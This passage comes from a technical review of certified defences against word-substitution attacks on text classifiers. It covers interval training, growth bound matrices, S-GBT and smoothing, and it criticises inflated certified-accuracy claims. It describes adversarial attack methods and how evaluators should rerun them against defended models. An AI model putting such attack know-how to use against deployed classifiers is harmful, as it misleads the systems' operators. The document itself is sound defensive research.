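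A CNN's ranges pass through the same few layers however long the review is, while an LSTM's pass through one step per word, or 215 steps for a 215-word review. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is why their LSTM had worse certified results than their CNN.

Training can keep the ranges narrow, at least over short distances. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to detect whether the first and last words of a sequence matched, while an attacker could change everything in between. It reached 100% certified accuracy on sequences of at most 10 words.

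### What interval training achieved on IMDB

To train a network for certification, Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the ordinary error and the worst error that the ranges permit, with 80% of the final weight on the worst case. They start with boxes of size zero and enlarge them gradually. These were the results in 2019 on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with the genetic attack supplying the upper bound:

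| Training | CNN: attacked | CNN: certified | LSTM: attacked | LSTM: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Random altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The interval-trained CNN's robust accuracy on these reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the CNN trained with random altered reviews, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. A certified accuracy near zero, like the 0.3% here, means only that the method could prove robustness on almost no reviews, not that the network is fragile.

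The interval-trained CNN is more robust than the interval-trained LSTM on this test. Its lower bound is well above the LSTM's upper bound, so the measured gap can't be due to loose proofs. Looseness may still have caused the gap during training. Interval training penalises the worst case that the ranges permit, so if the LSTM's ranges are looser, it gives up more accuracy to guard against versions of the text that don't exist. The result may therefore reflect how well interval training suits each design.

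Clean accuracy also fell, from 89% to 81% for the CNN. The interval-trained CNN scored only 86% on its own training reviews. But certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

The proof covers only the substitutes on the list, which here meant at most eight neighbours per word, filtered by a language model. A network can therefore raise its certified accuracy by relying on words that have no substitutes, which wouldn't help against an attacker with a longer list. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the vocabulary of the vectors they used to find neighbours. This only partly solved the problem, because 24,389 of the 50,000 remaining words also had no neighbours.

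Interval bounds also loosen with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no certified result for them on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially from layer to layer and become too loose to use. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the network's internals. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models with 1,000 altered copies per text, and reports certified accuracy separately for each number of replaced words. A smoothing certificate applies to the combined vote, not to a single run of the underlying network.

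### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud try to make the network less sensitive everywhere, without listing any substitutes. A growth bound matrix $M$ for a function $F$ is a table of limits on its slopes. For every output $i$, input $j$ and possible input $x$,

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij}$$

If a substitution changes input $j$ by $\delta_j$, output $i$ can change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. In principle, this bound can certify that substitutions won't change a review's label, provided the largest possible changes to the two class scores add up to less than the gap between them.

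In training, they add up all the entries of $M$ and use the total as a penalty:

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{ce}} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification error. For the CNN, each $M_{ij}$ comes straight from the size of the filter weights. This is much faster than interval training for an LSTM, at 25 seconds per pass through the IMDB data against almost five minutes.

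The table shows their IMDB results, with the CNN's accuracy first in each cell and the LSTM's second. ATFL and ASCC are forms of adversarial training, and SEM assigns synonyms a shared code before the text reaches the network.

| Defence | Clean | Under PWWS | Under the genetic attack | Under particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7%; 89.1% | 0.6%; 0.2% | 2.6%; 1.6% | 1.4%; 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7%; 77.6% | 75.9%; 67.5% | 76.0%; 67.8% | 75.9%; 67.6% |
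| ATFL | 85.0%; 85.1% | 63.6%; 72.2% | 66.8%; 75.5% | 64.7%; 74.0% |
| SEM | 87.6%; 86.8% | 62.2%; 61.9% | 63.5%; 63.7% | 61.5%; 62.2% |
| ASCC | 84.8%; 84.3% | 74.0%; 74.2% | 75.5%; 76.8% | 74.5%; 75.5% |
| Growth bound matrices | 90.2%; 89.6% | 76.3%; 76.8% | 76.6%; 77.8% | 84.3%; 84.3% |

The new penalty did best in every column, and it is the only defence here that didn't lower clean accuracy. But its lead over interval training on the CNN under PWWS is only 0.4 points, which is well within chance for 1,000 reviews. The interval-trained CNN also has the lower attack success rate. The published accuracies imply that PWWS flipped about 7% of its correct predictions, compared with about 15% for the CNN with the new penalty. The CNN with the new penalty still came out slightly ahead under attack because it classified more reviews correctly before the attack.

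It is unclear which substitutes the attacks could use. Bouri and Saoud describe PWWS as using WordNet and the swarm attack as using HowNet, but their settings also limit substitutes to eight neighbours in the GloVe vectors. The interval-trained networks scored almost the same under all three attacks, as one would expect if the attacks chose from the same short list of substitutes.

### A certified accuracy without a certificate

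Bouri and Saoud claim "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB in their introduction, about 16.7 points above interval training. Both numbers match the LSTM results under the particle-swarm attack, where their model scored 84.3% and the interval-trained one scored 67.6%. Accuracy after one attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, but certified accuracy has to be a lower bound. PWWS reduced the same LSTM's accuracy to 76.8%, which is too far below 84.3% for the certified figure to be credible on ordinary samples of 1,000 reviews.

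The paper defines only two measures, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Its appendix does not report how many reviews the matrices certify.

Turning the matrices into a certificate would take more work, especially for the LSTM. According to the appendix, the LSTM's matrix is computed only for the last cell in each reading direction. That cell's inputs are one word and the states from the rest of the review. A substitution in the middle of the review changes those states, and the matrix doesn't limit how much they change. Because all the cells share weights, the penalty probably makes the others less sensitive too, but that doesn't prove anything about the whole review.

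For the CNN, the matrix stops at the pooled values and leaves out the final layer. Halving the filter weights and constants and doubling the final-layer weights would therefore halve the penalty without changing any predictions. Bouri and Saoud also use weight decay, which discourages large weights but doesn't rule this out. The sum of the CNN's matrix fell from 10,475 to 4,010 with the penalty, but that fall is not evidence of robustness by itself, and the attack results are better evidence.

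### S-GBT

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method from slopes to curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. A smooth growth bound tensor $T$ limits every second derivative, so that $|\partial^2 F_i / \partial x_j \partial x_k| \le T_{ijk}$. They add the sum of its entries to the training penalty and prove that

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

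This guarantee can't be tighter than the bound from growth bound matrices, contrary to the paper's claim, because its first term is already that bound and its second term is never negative. Curvature would help if the first term used the actual slope at the original review, which can be much smaller than $M_{ij}$. Penalising curvature may still produce a better network.

The method also does nothing for a standard CNN, because the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere with the rectified linear function and max-pooling, as Bouri and colleagues acknowledge. They use tanh instead, so their CNN differs slightly in design from the ones in the rows above it.

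The reported gains are large, up to 23.4 points. But Bouri and colleagues changed the definition of accuracy under attack. They attack 1,000 correctly classified texts, as Alzantot and colleagues did, but set the results beside older ones, copied from the earlier paper, that cover all the sampled texts. Multiplying by clean accuracy makes the two roughly comparable:

| IMDB | S-GBT, as published | S-GBT, share of all reviews | Growth bound matrices |
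|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, PWWS | 80.3% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| CNN, genetic | 83.0% | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| CNN, particle swarm | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| LSTM, PWWS | 86.1% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| LSTM, genetic | 85.6% | 75.7% | 77.8% |
| LSTM, particle swarm | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |

On this basis, S-GBT is worse than its predecessor in all six comparisons, by 10 to 13 points for the CNN and up to about 3 points for the LSTM. Most of the CNN's deficit comes from its low clean accuracy of 79.4%.

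The headline claim is a "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions. This is again a particle-swarm result, for a CNN with a clean accuracy of 63.3%. A network that gets only 63.3% of the original texts right can't be right on every version of 90.7% of them. Under the attack, the CNN still classifies about 57% of all texts correctly, compared with 67.3% for growth bound matrices.

The tuning results also disagree with the main table. They give the LSTM's best accuracy under PWWS as 82.0% and the CNN's as 86.1%, while the main table gives 86.1% for the LSTM and 80.3% for the CNN. The two networks' results may have been swapped somewhere.

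### Re-testing a defended model

An evaluator has to rerun the whole attack against the classifier with its defence switched on. A shortcut is to keep the altered texts that fooled the undefended classifier and count how many the defended one classifies correctly. *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) takes this shortcut with an LSTM, a CNN and BERT. Its defences replace words at random and combine the resulting predictions, and the best of them reached 93.17% accuracy on stored attack texts.

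Stored adversarial texts are an easy test of a defence because most attacks stop when the text is barely misclassified, like the funeral directors review at 50.75% negative. Almost any disturbance, even a random one, might restore the correct label. An attacker who could query the defended system would keep changing words until a text fooled it. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should also submit the final text several times, since one wrong answer may be due to chance.

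Stored adversarial texts are useful for checking whether old attacks still work. Yoo and Qi report that BERT trained with A2T classified over 70% of these texts correctly on IMDB and Yelp, where the original model classified none correctly. But they also reran the attacks on the retrained models, and those are the results to use for robustness.

The new attacks should include substitutes that the defender didn't plan for. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, build a dictionary of substitutions that often flip sentiment predictions, such as "brainy" for "brilliant", and reverse them before classifying a text. They collected the substitutions with a modified TextFooler, starting from the 200 most frequent suitable words in IMDB. The defence did better than its rivals against three of four attacks, but it can't reverse a substitution that isn't in the dictionary.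 Interval training has the same limit, since its proof covers only the substitutes on its list. An evaluator can test for this weakness by certifying the classifier with one source of substitutes, attacking it with another, such as HowNet, and having people judge whether the successful attacks are valid.

It also helps to use at least one label-only attack. A defence may make the probabilities less informative without correcting the classifier's wrong answers. That would stop PWWS or TextFooler from finding those errors, but it wouldn't affect an attack that doesn't use the probabilities.

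Evaluators should report clean accuracy on the same reviews alongside each of these results. A program that labels every review positive has an attack success rate of zero, and only its clean accuracy shows that it is a poor classifier. For a certified defence, evaluators should report clean, after-attack and certified accuracy together, and name the list of substitutes that the certified accuracy covers.

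These results don't clearly rank the two designs. In Bouri and Saoud's IMDB results, the CNN is about 8 points ahead of the LSTM after interval training, the LSTM is about 9 points ahead after ATFL, and they are within about a point of each other after the other three defences. Certified accuracy is also hard to compare across designs, because the same method can give tight bounds for a shallow CNN and loose ones for a long recurrence. If one network's certified accuracy is higher than another's after-attack accuracy on the same reviews and substitutes, the first is more robust there. If the networks' ranges between certified and after-attack accuracy overlap, a higher certified accuracy may only mean that the network was easier to analyse.
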